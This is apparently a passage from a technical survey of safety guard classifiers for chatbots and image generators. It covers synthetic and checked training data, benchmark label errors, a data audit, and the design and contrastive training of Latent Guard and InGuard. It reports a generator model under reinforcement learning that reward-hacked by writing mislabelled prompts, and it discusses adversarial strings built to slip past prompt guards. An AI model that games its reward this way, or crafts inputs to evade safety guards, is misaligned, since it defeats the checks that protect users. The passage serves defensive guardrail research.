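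Řeháček and colleagues also tested whether the score follows urgency or only wording. Changing a query's grade moved its medical score 3.7 times as much, and its psychological score 6.2 times as much, as paraphrasing the query without changing its grade.

Their results also suggest that synthetic test sets can overstate how well models perform on real queries. Agreement between the comparison language models and the clinicians was 0.94 to 0.99 on synthetic queries, but only 0.64 to 0.89 on real ones.

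### What checking and filtering add

In *GRAID*, Kazemi Rad, Purpura and colleagues (2025) directly tested the effect of checking by training the same classifiers on checked and unchecked text. The Capital One team took 600 examples per category from each of two public datasets, BeaverTails and WildGuard, and added synthetic examples in two stages.

The first stage uses a geometric constraint. The team trained a language model to reconstruct an example from its category and a single target vector, the sum of the example's token embeddings. They added a penalty to the usual training loss to keep the new text close to the target. The penalty is a weighted average of the distances between the target and the new text's tokens, with most of the weight on the nearest token. For example, tokens at distances 1 and 3 get weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the penalty is 1.24. A single vector contains too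 little information to recover the exact wording, so the model produces a new prompt close to the old one. This stage adds 600 examples per category.

The second stage is a reflection loop. A language model rewrites an example, and the rewrite must pass three checks:

- Its embedding must be far enough from the original's.
- A second language model must judge that it still belongs to the same category.
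- The second model must also confirm that the rewrite makes at least one of the requested changes.

If a rewrite fails, the first model gets the reason and tries again. This stage adds 1,200 examples per category. For comparison, the team trained classifiers on the same number of raw rewrites, including ones the checks rejected. The table gives the F1 scores of two small text classifiers, ModernBERT and RoBERTa.

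| Classifier and dataset | Original examples | With first stage | With both stages | With both stages, unchecked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModernBERT, BeaverTails | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| ModernBERT, WildGuard | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| RoBERTa, BeaverTails | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| RoBERTa, WildGuard | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Checked rewrites beat unchecked ones every time, by one to five points. Adding the unchecked rewrites doubled the size of the first-stage training set but barely changed F1 on average. It would be useful to also test 2,400 original examples per category, a missing comparison that would show how the synthetic text compares with collecting more data. *BARRED* (2026), which covers guards trained purely on synthetic text and has models debate whether a label is right, also found label checking critical in its ablations.

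Filtering synthetic prompts by similarity to real ones produced a larger gain in one experiment. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier at Apple and tested it on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations. Its F1 was 0.49 without synthetic prompts, 0.59 with 100,000, and 0.55 with a million. When the team kept only synthetic prompts whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 to real ones, F1 rose to 0.77. The real prompts came from ToxicChat's validation set, so the result shows the value of matching known traffic. The same filter could remove examples of harms that users haven't tried yet. *Fence* (2026) instead proposes having one model write prompts while another tries to tell them from real ones.

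Ilin and colleagues also looked for wrong labels using the training loss, which is high when the classifier's prediction disagrees with the label. Removing examples with persistently high loss raised F1 from 0.49 to 0.59 on ToxicChat and from 0.83 to 0.87 on WildGuard. However, correctly labelled borderline cases can also have a high loss, so this cleaning may remove some of the most useful examples.

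The same ambiguity spoiled their attempt to generate harder prompts. First they fine-tuned a language model on examples that were difficult for a small classifier, had it write 10,000 prompts, and trained the classifier on them. Then they added reinforcement learning, which rewarded the language model for prompts on which the classifier had a high loss. The table shows the results on ToxicChat. AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds.

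| Training data | F1 | AUPR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cleaned data only | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| With prompts from the fine-tuned model | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| With prompts after one round of reinforcement learning | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| With prompts after two rounds | 0.47 | 0.69 |

Fine-tuning lowered F1 but improved AUPR, and it raised F1 by two to four points on three other test sets. Reinforcement learning did not help in the first round and made results worse in the second. The team read the generated prompts and found that the model had learned to write unsafe prompts when asked for safe ones, and safe prompts when asked for unsafe ones. One of its "safe" prompts was a request for a way to manipulate people. A wrong label raises the loss as effectively as a hard example does and is easier to produce. One fix would be to give the reward only after independently checking the label.

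### Wrong labels in benchmarks

Benchmarks contain wrong labels too, which can make a guard look worse than it is. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that Astroware reviewed 1,420 apparent errors by its guards and found that the benchmark was wrong in 51.5% of them. The benchmark was wrong in 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the apparent false alarms. One benchmark, for instance, labelled "Tell me a joke about men" harmful. Correcting these labels raised the smaller guard's F1 from 0.909 to 0.953.

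That increase is hard to interpret because Astroware reviewed only cases where the guard disagreed with the label, and judged them by its own rules. A wrong label that the guard matched still counted as a success. *CourtGuard* (2026) used a stricter standard and changed a label only if three people all agreed. It still changed 14.67% of labels in BeaverTails and 14.44% in ToxicChat, though it also started from disagreements with a model. Error rates this high make the absolute F1 scores on these datasets doubtful. Comparisons between versions of one classifier are safer because every version is scored against the same labels.

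### Auditing a synthetic set before training

An operator can combine these methods into an audit, with a small trial before the full training run:

1. Define each label in writing, with borderline examples. Set aside a few hundred real prompts with human labels, and don't use them to write or filter the synthetic ones.
2. Remove duplicates and refusals. Astroware found a refusal in Swahili stored as a harmless prompt. Then group each prompt with its partner, translations and rewordings, and keep each group on one side of the split between training and test.
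3. Draw a random sample from every category, separately for harmful and harmless prompts. Have two people label it without seeing the existing labels. If 40 of 400 labels are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 7% and 13%. If none of 300 are wrong, it is probably below 1%. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) advises fixing the possible labels beforehand, keeping the sampling random, and allowing for mistakes by the experts.
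4. Use human reviewers where the checking model is weak. In a trial with Amharic, the model that checked translations for *HaloGuard 1.0* rejected 29 of 30 harmful prompts that a manual review found accurate.
5. Try to predict the labels from length, sentiment or language alone. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, accuracy should be close to 50%. If sentiment alone gives 70%, rewrite the pairs.
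6. Train a simple classifier to tell synthetic prompts from real ones, and look at which features give the synthetic ones away. Also list the real prompts that have no close synthetic neighbour, since these reveal gaps in coverage.
7. Train a small trial guard and read the examples with the highest loss. Correct the wrong labels and keep the examples that are merely hard.
8. Train the trial guard again on the checked set and on an equal number of unchecked examples, and compare the two versions on the real prompts from step 1. If the checked set doesn't do better, revise the checks before the full training run.

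## Reading a prompt in the generator's own text encoder

Pairs such as "a man gets murdered" and "a man gets kissed" are useful for training only if the guard can detect the difference in the text encoder's output. CLIP produces an embedding for each token and for an added end marker, whose embedding summarises the whole prompt. A guard can use that summary, average the token embeddings, or give some tokens more weight. Latent Guard weights the tokens with a small trained layer, while InGuard averages them.

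### Why the encoder's own distances are a poor guide

A guard that needs no training could apply a threshold to CLIP's own distances between a prompt and the concepts. Liu and colleagues tested this as a baseline. On captions about the training concepts, its AUC was 0.697 when the caption contained the concept word, 0.587 for synonyms and 0.504 for adversarial strings, which is no better than guessing.

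Most of a prompt's embedding comes from words other than the harmful one. Suppose a prompt's vector is the sum of its word vectors, which all have the same length and are at right angles to each other. "A man gets murdered" then has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with "murdered", but 0.75 with "a man gets kissed", because the two prompts share three of their four words. A caption of twenty different words has a similarity of only 0.22 with any one of them.

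CLIP comes fairly close to adding up words like this. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) compared the embeddings of 5,000 two-word phrases, such as "bird, swamp", with the sums of the embeddings for each word. The average cosine similarity was 0.87 for CLIP ViT-L/14, the model size that Liu and colleagues used. It was 0.99 for Word2Vec, an older method that gives every word one fixed vector, and 0.79 for BERT, a language model that adjusts each word to its context. The single-word prompts given to CLIP had an average similarity of 0.65 with each other, partly because they all began with "a photo of a". Even unrelated prompts therefore have fairly similar embeddings, which leaves a narrow range in which to set a threshold.

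CLIP's embeddings also represent some kinds of word more weakly than others. *Lang3DSG* (2023) plotted the embeddings of 19,683 phrases, each with a subject, a predicate and an object. The phrases grouped by subject and somewhat by object, but hardly at all by predicate, the part that distinguishes "murdered" from "kissed". *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) measured how well CLIP's summary embedding reveals an edited word in a caption. Compared with a simple count of the words, the embedding kept 94% of the signal for colours but only 19% for spatial relations. With the rest of the caption removed, the figure for spatial relations rose to 52%, so the surrounding text caused part of the loss. Neither experiment tested violent verbs, so the loss for "murdered" could be larger or smaller.

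CLIP's training may help explain this. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* suggests that matching captions with pictures makes the network more likely to detect prominent keywords than the structure of a phrase.

Embeddings can still contain the information needed to detect harmful prompts when the distances between them are a poor guide. In *SafeGuider*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained a three-layer network only on CLIP's summary embeddings. They used a form of cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, which penalises a network for giving the correct label a low probability. The network missed at most 5.48% of the harmful prompts in any test set. It wrongly flagged 0.70% of harmless captions from the source used in training and 0.15% of those from COCO.

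These rates are much better than Latent Guard's, but the task was probably easier. All the harmless prompts came from collections of picture captions, and all the harmful ones from collections of attacks on image generators. One of the harmful examples ends with an artist's name and the website ArtStation, which is common in hobbyists' prompts and rare in captions. The network may have learned to recognise style as well as harm. A test with harmless prompts from users of image generators would show how much style affected the results. The prompts in each CoPro pair differ less in style because one language model wrote both, though they may still differ in tone.

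A guard can also examine the tokens separately to avoid the losses in the summary. *PurifyGen* (2025) compares each token's distance from unsafe concepts with its distance from clean ones. According to the paper, measuring only cosine similarity to a list of toxic concepts is unreliable, because an embedding can be close to both safe and unsafe directions or to neither. Latent Guard instead learns which tokens matter for each concept.

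### The Embedding Mapping Layer

The layer uses cross-attention, a standard method for letting one text determine how much weight each part of another text receives. Let z_c be the list of token embeddings for the concept and z_p the list for the prompt. The layer has several attention heads, which are parallel copies of the same calculation with different weights. Each head computes:

- queries from the concept: Q = z_c W_Q
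- keys from the prompt: K = z_p W_K
- values from the prompt: V = z_p W_V
- attention weights: A = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d)
- output: h = A V

W_Q, W_K and W_V are tables of numbers that the guard learns in training, and d is the length of each query, key and value. Multiplying a query by a key gives a score for how relevant that prompt token is to the concept. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. The output is a weighted average of the prompt's values.

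A final linear layer combines the outputs of all the heads into the prompt embedding, h_p. A separate linear layer turns the concept into its own embedding, h_c. Liu and colleagues call h_p a "conditional embedding" because it depends on the concept as well as the prompt. With 578 concepts on the blocklist, one prompt has 578 embeddings, and the guard compares each with its own concept. For the prompt "a drunk man waves a gun", most of the weight should fall on the last word when the concept is "gun" and on "drunk" when it is "alcoholic". The concept embeddings don't depend on the prompt, so an operator can compute them in advance.

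The paper's formulas produce a separate row for each token of the concept, so a two-token concept such as "physical abuse" gives two rows. The paper does not explain how these rows become a single vector, although averaging them would be the simplest way.

*Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) also uses harmful concepts as queries, but applies them to the partly denoised image instead of the prompt.

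### A worked example with one head

For the concept "murder" and the prompt "a man gets murdered", a single head might give scores, after division by √d, of 0 for "a", "man" and "gets", and 3 for "murdered". With d = 128, a score of 3 corresponds to a raw product of about 34. Since e⁰ = 1 and e³ ≈ 20.1, the exponentials of the four scores add up to 3 × 1 + 20.1 = 23.1.

| Token | Score | e to the power of the score | Weight |
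| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0 | 1 | 4.3% |
| man | 0 | 1 | 4.3% |
| gets | 0 | 1 | 4.3% |
| murdered | 3 | 20.1 | 87.0% |

Suppose that "murdered" has the value (0, 1), the other three words have the value (1, 0), and the concept's embedding is (0, 1). The head's output is 0.87 × (0, 1) + 0.13 × (1, 0) = (0.13, 0.87), which has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the concept. A plain average of the four values would be (0.75, 0.25), with a similarity of 0.32.

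Suppose that all four words in "a man gets kissed" score 0. Each gets a weight of 25%, because the weights must add up to 1 even when no word is relevant. If "kissed" has the value (1, 0) like the other words, the output is (1, 0) and its similarity to "murder" is 0. So the weights alone can't show that a concept is absent. The values must also differ between harmful and harmless words, and the contrastive loss trains both the weights and the values.

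Long prompts dilute the weights. If nineteen harmless words score 0 and "murdered" still scores 3, the weight on "murdered" falls from 87% to 51%. Its score would have to rise to nearly 5 to bring the weight back to 87%.

### Heads, width and the removal of cross-attention

Liu and colleagues tried different numbers of heads and different widths (d). The table gives the AUC on captions about the training concepts and how often the concept nearest to an unsafe caption was correct. The last column averages these three measures and the AUC on adversarial captions.

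| Heads | Width | Plain captions | Synonyms | Right concept nearest | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16 | 0.971 | 0.914 | 83.1% | 0.906 |
| 1 | 128 | 0.974 | 0.902 | 87.4% | 0.913 |
| 1 | 256 | 0.977 | 0.905 | 88.2% | 0.917 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.984 | 0.905 | 90.3% | 0.925 |
| 16 | 128 | 0.985 | 0.914 | 93.1% | 0.935 |
| 16 | 256 | 0.985 | 0.918 | 93.2% | 0.933 |

The guard uses 16 heads and a width of 128. Extra heads mainly help it identify the right concept. At a width of 128, going from one head to sixteen improved concept identification by almost six points but AUC by only about one point. The average implies that AUC on adversarial captions also changed little, from roughly 0.90 to 0.91. An operator who only needs to decide whether to block a prompt could use a much smaller layer, but more heads would help one who wants to record which concept triggered the block.

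The published size of the layer, 1.3 million parameters, is hard to reconcile with the formulas. CLIP ViT-L/14 represents each token with 768 numbers, so the queries, keys and values for 16 heads of width 128 would need 3 × 16 × 768 × 128 weights, or 4.7 million. The heads may share some weights, or d may mean something different in the code. Anyone rebuilding the layer should take the sizes from the released code.

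In another experiment, the team replaced cross-attention with a simpler layer and trained it the same way. The table shows the AUC of both versions and of the full layer on OpenCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on a different dataset.

| Test captions | Full layer on CLIP | Without cross-attention | Full layer on OpenCLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training concepts, plain | 0.985 | 0.975 | 0.982 |
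| Training concepts, synonym | 0.914 | 0.908 | 0.892 |
| Training concepts, adversarial | 0.908 | 0.818 | 0.871 |
| Held-out concepts, plain | 0.944 | 0.947 | 0.912 |
| Held-out concepts, synonym | 0.913 | 0.896 | 0.868 |
| Held-out concepts, adversarial | 0.915 | 0.866 | 0.940 |

Cross-attention makes little difference when the caption contains the concept word. On plain captions about held-out concepts, the simpler layer did slightly better, but the gap was only 0.003. The benefit of cross-attention is much clearer on adversarial captions, where removing it lowered AUC for training concepts from 0.908 to 0.818. The share of unsafe-safe pairs that the guard ranks in the wrong order therefore doubled, from about 9% to 18%.

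Liu and colleagues conclude that cross-attention helps the guard interpret the tokens related to the concept. That is plausible, but they call the replacement an MLP (a small ordinary network) in the text and a convolution in the table's caption. Without its size, it's hard to tell how much of the gap comes from attention and how much from the replacement having fewer weights.

### Changing from CLIP to OpenCLIP

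The layer works only with the encoder it was trained on, because other encoders arrange their embeddings differently. An operator who switches to a generator with a different encoder must therefore retrain the layer. Liu and colleagues did this for the OpenCLIP encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1, using the same data.

AUC fell on five of the six test sets, by between 0.003 and 0.045, so a newer or larger encoder isn't automatically better for a guard. Liu and colleagues think AUC fell because OpenCLIP's training data made its embeddings less suitable for identifying concepts, but they did not test this explanation separately.

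On adversarial captions about held-out concepts, AUC instead rose from 0.915 to 0.940, while accuracy fell from 81.9% to 78.4%. The guard ranked these prompts better, but its threshold suited them less well because each version used one threshold for all six sets. The supplement also doesn't specify whether the team generated new adversarial strings for OpenCLIP. If they reused strings optimised against CLIP, the test was not equally hard for both encoders.

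Both encoders belong to the CLIP family, so these experiments don't show how the layer would perform on the large language models that encode prompts for many newer generators.

### Averaging the tokens of a larger encoder

*InGuard*, from September 2026, tests a simpler method on such encoders. Its prompt classifier averages the embeddings of all the real tokens and leaves out padding:

average = Σ mᵢ eᵢ / Σ mᵢ

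Here eᵢ is the embedding of token i, and mᵢ is 1 for a real token and 0 for padding. In "a man gets murdered", each word gets a weight of 25%, whereas "murdered" gets 87% in the cross-attention example. Equal weighting hurts less than it seems to, because a large language model's embedding of a token also reflects the words before it.

A small network then grades the average on separate scales for pornography, gore and five protected cartoon characters. The team trained it with ordinary cross-entropy on graded prompts.

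The team compared this classifier with two external ones, built on the multilingual text encoders mE5 and mBERT. In the table, accuracy is the share of prompts that got exactly the right grade, and false alarms are the share of benign prompts flagged as risky.

| Image model | Text encoder | Guard parameters | Pornography accuracy | Gore accuracy | Character accuracy | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
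| Any (external) | mE5-base | 282.0 million | 90.67% | 93.65% | 97.19% | 8.01% |
| Any (external) | mBERT | 181.8 million | 89.15% | 92.63% | 96.12% | 13.08% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | Qwen3-4B | 5.8 million | 93.01% | 95.20% | 98.15% | 6.56% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.8 million | 93.19% | 95.51% | 98.23% | 4.97% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B and ByT5 | 6.8 million | 93.61% | 95.58% | 98.38% | 4.94% |
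| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | Qwen3-8B | 15.8 million | 93.76% | 95.83% | 98.76% | 4.94% |
| InternVL-U | InternVL3.5 | 7.4 million | 93.21% | 95.52% | 98.23% | 3.80% |

InGuard's classifier did better than both external classifiers in every column and on every image model. Compared with mE5, it made 25% to 33% fewer errors on the pornography scale, and its false alarm rate was 1.5 to 4.2 points lower. The choice among the five newer encoders mattered much less, since pornography accuracy varied by only 0.75 points across them.

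Like InGuard, the mE5 classifier is a small network on an unchanged encoder. Its encoder has 278 million parameters, but the trained part has only about 4 million, fewer than any of InGuard's classifiers. InGuard therefore adds fewer parameters overall only because it reuses the generator's encoder. The similar design also makes this a fairly direct comparison of encoders, in which the larger ones performed better.

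Two details make the results somewhat less impressive. A Qwen model wrote the labels, and four of the five generators use Qwen encoders, so the classifiers may partly reproduce the way Qwen models label prompts. The classifier also flagged 35% to 47% of the prompts that led to safe pictures, depending on the generator, and mE5 flagged about as many. Many of these prompts were labelled risky even though the pictures turned out safe. A flag doesn't necessarily mean a refusal, since InGuard tries to alter many flagged prompts first.

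Among prompts that did lead to unsafe pictures, InGuard's classifier flagged between 95.1% and 98.8%, compared with 93.4% to 97.6% for mE5.

### Whether a guard needs cross-attention or contrastive training

InGuard's results show that a guard can grade a few fixed kinds of harm well without cross-attention or contrastive training. An operator with a stable policy, thousands of labelled prompts and a generator with a large encoder has good reason to try the simpler design first.

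InGuard's results don't show that its simpler design is better than Latent Guard's. No experiment has tested the two systems on the same data, and their accuracy figures are not comparable. Latent Guard makes a yes-or-no decision about each prompt in CoPro, which has equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts. InGuard grades prompts on several scales, and about three quarters of its test prompts are harmless on any one scale. Its training and test prompts also come from the same pipeline. A difference between 93% on one set and 87% on the other could be due to the encoder, the data, the labels or the design of the guard.

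InGuard's classifier has a fixed set of outputs, so adding a sixth cartoon character would require new labels and more training, whereas Latent Guard would need only a new entry on its list. InGuard's main comparison doesn't include gibberish strings optimised against the encoder, the inputs on which cross-attention helped Latent Guard most.

Evidence from language models suggests that attention doesn't always beat a plain average. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) compared the two on the same data, using safety monitors that examine a model's internal representation of its answers. Attention performed about as well as averaging when the monitor stayed with one model and used its ordinary representations, but consistently worse when the monitor used relative coordinates designed to transfer between models. Balancing the harmful and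 harmless examples helped substantially. An attention layer has to learn which tokens to use, and rare harmful examples provide little training for that. The result may not carry over to Latent Guard, because CoPro is already balanced and Latent Guard's concepts give its attention extra guidance.

Liu and colleagues' plain classifier was less accurate than Latent Guard on outside data, which is some evidence for contrastive training with concepts. But the classifier used CLIP, and a stronger encoder might shrink the gap. A proper test would train eight guards on the same prompts, one for each combination of encoder (CLIP or Qwen3-4B), pooling method (averaging or cross-attention) and loss (cross-entropy or contrastive). Testing all eight on familiar harms, new concepts and adversarial strings would show which parts of Latent Guard's design are still worth keeping with a larger encoder.

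## Training with a contrastive loss

The Embedding Mapping Layer starts with random weights, so its embeddings of concepts and prompts don't line up usefully at first. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the embeddings are badly arranged. Liu and colleagues took their loss from *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues, 2020), which used it to train networks that sort photographs into classes.

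### The supervised contrastive loss

Each training step uses a batch, which is a small sample of the training data. In the original version, every item in the batch takes a turn as the anchor. The loss for anchor i is:

L(i) = −(1/|P(i)|) × Σₚ log [ exp(zᵢ · zₚ / τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ · zₐ / τ) ]

- zᵢ is the anchor's embedding, scaled to length 1, and zₚ and zₐ are the embeddings of other items.
- P(i) is the set of positives, which are the other items with the anchor's label, and |P(i)| is their number. The index p runs over this set.
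- A(i) is every item in the batch except the anchor, so it includes both positives and negatives. The index a runs over this set.
- zᵢ · zₚ is a dot product, which equals the cosine similarity because both vectors have length 1.
- τ is the temperature, a positive number that controls how much a difference in similarity matters.
- exp(x) is e to the power x, and log is the natural logarithm.

The fraction in square brackets is a softmax, like the one that sets the attention weights. It gives each item in the batch a share, and the shares add up to 1. The loss is close to 0 when a positive's share is close to 1, because the logarithm of 1 is 0, and it is large when the negatives' shares make up most of the total. The loss for the batch is the sum over all anchors.

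The exact form of the loss strongly affects accuracy. When Khosla and colleagues moved the average over positives inside the logarithm, accuracy on the ImageNet photo collection fell from 78.7% to 67.4%. With the average outside the logarithm, their loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on the same network by only 0.5 percentage points, 78.7% to 78.2%. A contrastive loss therefore doesn't guarantee a much better classifier, and a guard's results depend heavily on which items serve as positives and negatives.

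### How Latent Guard fills a batch

Latent Guard's batch has 64 concepts, each with one unsafe caption and the safe rewrite of that caption, which makes 128 prompts. Only the concepts act as anchors. When the anchor is "murder", the other roles are:

- Positive: its own unsafe caption, "a man gets murdered".
- Hard negative: the paired safe caption, "a man gets kissed".
- Other negatives: the 63 unsafe captions and 63 safe captions that belong to the other concepts.

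Writing s(c, x) for the cosine similarity between a concept c and a prompt x, and u for the concept's own unsafe caption, the loss for one concept is:

L(c) = −log [ exp(s(c, u) / τ) / ( exp(s(c, u) / τ) + Σₙ exp(s(c, n) / τ) ) ]

Here n runs over the 127 negatives. Each anchor has only one positive, so the average over positives in the original formula disappears. Latent Guard therefore doesn't use the supervised loss's ability to handle many positives per anchor, which distinguishes it from earlier contrastive losses. When Khosla and colleagues tested the supervised loss on photographs, accuracy rose from 69.3% with one positive per anchor to 76.6% with three and 78.5% with about thirteen. CoPro has enough captions to give each concept several positives, but Liu and colleagues don't report trying this.

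They also don't allow a concept to appear twice in a batch. Suppose "murder" appeared with both "a man gets murdered" and "a detective finds a murder victim". The first caption would be the positive for one copy of the concept and a negative for the other. The two copies have identical embeddings, so one term in the loss would pull the caption towards the same point that another term pushed it away from. Even with perfect embeddings, each copy's loss could not fall below log 2, or about 0.69, because each caption would get at most half the probability.

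Counting both captions as positives would also handle a repeated concept and would remove most, but not all, of the conflict. *SINCERE* (2023) makes explicit in its notation that the supervised loss keeps an anchor's other positives in the denominator, so raising one positive's share still lowers the others'. An operator who tried several positives per concept could leave the others out of the denominator, as Khosla and colleagues did with surplus positives when they limited the number per anchor.

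Because no concept can repeat within a batch, the batch size can't exceed the number of training concepts. This limit hardly matters for a batch size of 64 with 578 concepts. In the version of the guard trained on 75 concepts, each batch of 64 would contain almost all of them.

### A worked example

Take the anchor "murder", a temperature of 0.1, and only four prompts. The last two captions are invented.

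| Prompt | Role | Similarity to "murder" | Similarity / 0.1 | e to that power | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "a man gets murdered" | positive | 0.6 | 6 | 403.4 | 72.4% |
| "a man gets kissed" | paired safe prompt | 0.5 | 5 | 148.4 | 26.6% |
| "a crowd salutes a fascist leader" | other unsafe prompt | 0.1 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.5% |
| "a crowd applauds a teacher" | other safe prompt | 0.1 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.5% |

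The loss is −log(0.724), or about 0.32. Without the paired safe prompt, the positive's share would be 403.4 out of 408.9, or 98.7%, and the loss would be about 0.013. By that measure the layer would have almost nothing left to learn, even though it still places "a man gets kissed" nearly as close to "murder" as the prompt that describes a murder.

The shares also determine how the weights change. Khosla and colleagues derived the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction and strength of each correction. The loss pushes each negative away from the anchor in proportion to its share, and pulls the positive closer in proportion to the share it lacks. In the example, the paired safe prompt receives 96% of the push on negatives. Adding it also makes the pull on the positive about 21 times as strong, because the missing share rises from 1.3% to 27.6%.

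The two captions share most of their words, so the layer can separate them only by treating "murdered" and "kissed" differently. If training lowers the similarity of "a man gets kissed" from 0.5 to 0.2 and nothing else changes, the loss falls from 0.32 to 0.03.

A real batch has 126 other negatives instead of two, and together they can outweigh the paired prompt. If all 126 had a similarity of 0.1, their exponentials would add up to 342, more than twice the paired prompt's 148. But most of them are easy to push away. Once their similarity falls to −0.2, their exponentials add up to only 17, and the paired prompt gets about 90% of the push. So the layer plausibly learns to tell apart captions about different subjects first, and later learns mostly from the close pairs.

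The temperature controls how strongly the loss concentrates on those pairs. The table uses the four similarities from the example.

| Temperature | Push on the safe pair, compared with each easy negative | Safe pair's share of all push |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5 times | 43% |
| 0.1 | 55 times | 96% |
| 0.07 | 303 times | 99% |

Khosla and colleagues got their best accuracy at a temperature of 0.1, and found that choosing the temperature well improved accuracy by nearly three points. Very low temperatures made training numerically unstable. Pham and colleagues used 0.07 for UniGuard. Liu and colleagues don't report the temperature they used for Latent Guard, so 0.1 is only an illustrative value for it.

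### Training without safe prompts

Liu and colleagues retrained the guard without any safe prompts in the loss, which left 63 negatives per concept, all unsafe captions about other concepts. The table compares the AUC of this guard, the full guard, and CLIP's own distances without further training.

| Test captions | Full guard | Without safe prompts | CLIP distances, no training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
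| Training concepts, plain | 0.985 | 0.922 | 0.697 |
| Training concepts, synonym | 0.914 | 0.607 | 0.587 |
| Training concepts, adversarial | 0.908 | 0.587 | 0.504 |
| Held-out concepts, plain | 0.944 | 0.813 | 0.733 |
| Held-out concepts, synonym | 0.913 | 0.611 | 0.596 |
| Held-out concepts, adversarial | 0.915 | 0.617 | 0.560 |

The guard trained without safe prompts still does well on plain captions about the training concepts, at 0.922, but on synonyms it is only about two points better than untrained CLIP. The layer therefore learned to detect the concept word and very little else. Almost all of the guard's advantage over a word list on rephrased prompts depends on including safe prompts in training.

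This happens because of the negatives. If every caption in the batch is unsafe, the layer only has to distinguish murder captions from fascism captions, and it can do that partly by setting, since murder scenes tend to take place in alleys and fascist scenes tend to include marches with flags. But the safe rewrite of a murder caption may keep the alley. A layer that relied on settings would place the rewrite close to "murder" too, and would do badly on a test made of unsafe captions and their rewrites. A caption that contains the concept word gives the layer an extra signal, but if a synonym replaces that word, the layer is left with mostly the setting.

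Another possible cause is that a prompt's embedding depends on the concept used as the query. In the paper's formulas, each training prompt goes through the layer with its own concept, so the fascism caption keeps "fascism" as its query even when it acts as a negative for "murder". When the guard is in use, nearly all the query concepts are absent from the prompt. The paired safe prompt is the only negative that resembles this, because the layer processes "a man gets kissed" with "murder" as the query and the loss then compares the result with "murder". Without safe prompts, the layer would never be trained on a query that matches nothing in the prompt. The released code may handle the other negatives differently, so anyone rebuilding the guard should check this.

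The experiment shows that safe prompts are essential, but not that they must be close rewrites. Removing them took away the hard negative, every other harmless caption, and about half of all the negatives. The test sets also use safe captions from the same source, which gave the full guard an advantage because it had been trained on that style. Two further runs would separate these effects. One would keep the safe captions of other concepts and drop only the paired one. The other would replace each rewrite with an unrelated harmless caption, such as one from COCO. If the guard from the second run matched the full guard on synonyms, operators could avoid writing pairs.

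### Whether a notion of safety emerged

Liu and colleagues were surprised that safe and unsafe captions formed separate regions in their plot of the trained embeddings, since the loss uses no safe or unsafe labels. They hypothesize that forcing apart the embeddings of similar prompts led to high-level notions of "safe" and "unsafe".

The roles in the batch suggest a simpler explanation. A safe caption is never a positive, so the loss only pushes it away from all 64 concepts in each batch, whereas each unsafe caption is also pulled towards one concept. The loss never compares two prompts with each other, so nothing spreads the safe captions out. The layer can lower the loss by sending them all to one region far from every concept. The training therefore uses the labels after all, because they determine which prompts can be positives.

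On this explanation, the layer has learned to distinguish "the concept is present" from "the concept is absent". On CoPro, this matches the distinction between unsafe and safe because every concept on the list is supposed to be harmful, but the two distinctions differ for a harm that isn't on the list. A small experiment could test which explanation is right by training the same layer on harmless concepts such as "bicycle", with captions that contain a bicycle and rewrites that don't. If two regions appear again, the separation doesn't depend on a notion of safety.

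The plot is also weak evidence. It uses t-SNE, a method that flattens a space of many dimensions into two and is designed to keep close neighbours close. The sizes of groups and the distances between them often mean little, and they can change with the settings. The mixed picture for untrained CLIP also doesn't show that its embeddings lack the information needed to detect harmful prompts, since SafeGuider's classifier could use them to do so.

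Liu and colleagues also gave the layer the correct concept for each caption when they made the plot. For a safe caption, this was the concept of the unsafe caption it was written from. In use, the relevant concept isn't given and the guard has to try them all, so the plot shows a simpler case than actual use.

Measurements in the full space are more convincing. One is the guard's AUC, which confirms that the trained embeddings separate the two kinds of caption but doesn't show why. Pham and colleagues backed up their own t-SNE plot with a retrieval test. UniGuard's training data contains several versions of each case, such as a prompt and an agent's record of actions. The test checks whether an input's nearest neighbour is another version of the same case. This was true for 3.0% of inputs before training, 18.1% after training without the contrastive loss, and 43.1% with it. A comparable test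 for Latent Guard could check whether the nearest neighbours of harmful prompts about unlisted harms are safe or unsafe captions.

### Other losses and the data they need

Other losses also arrange embeddings by comparison. The choice depends largely on what data the operator has.

| Loss | Data it needs | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised contrastive, as in Latent Guard | A matching prompt for each anchor, and a batch of prompts that don't match | Some negatives may really match |
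| Triplet | Sets of one anchor, one positive and one negative | Choosing the triplets and the margin |
| CoSENT (pair ranking) | Pairs with a label or score for how similar they should be | Coarse or wrong labels |
| Prototype | Several examples of every group | Groups too varied to have one centre |

The triplet loss requires the positive to be more similar to the anchor than the negative is, by at least a margin m:

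L = max(0, s(anchor, negative) − s(anchor, positive) + m)

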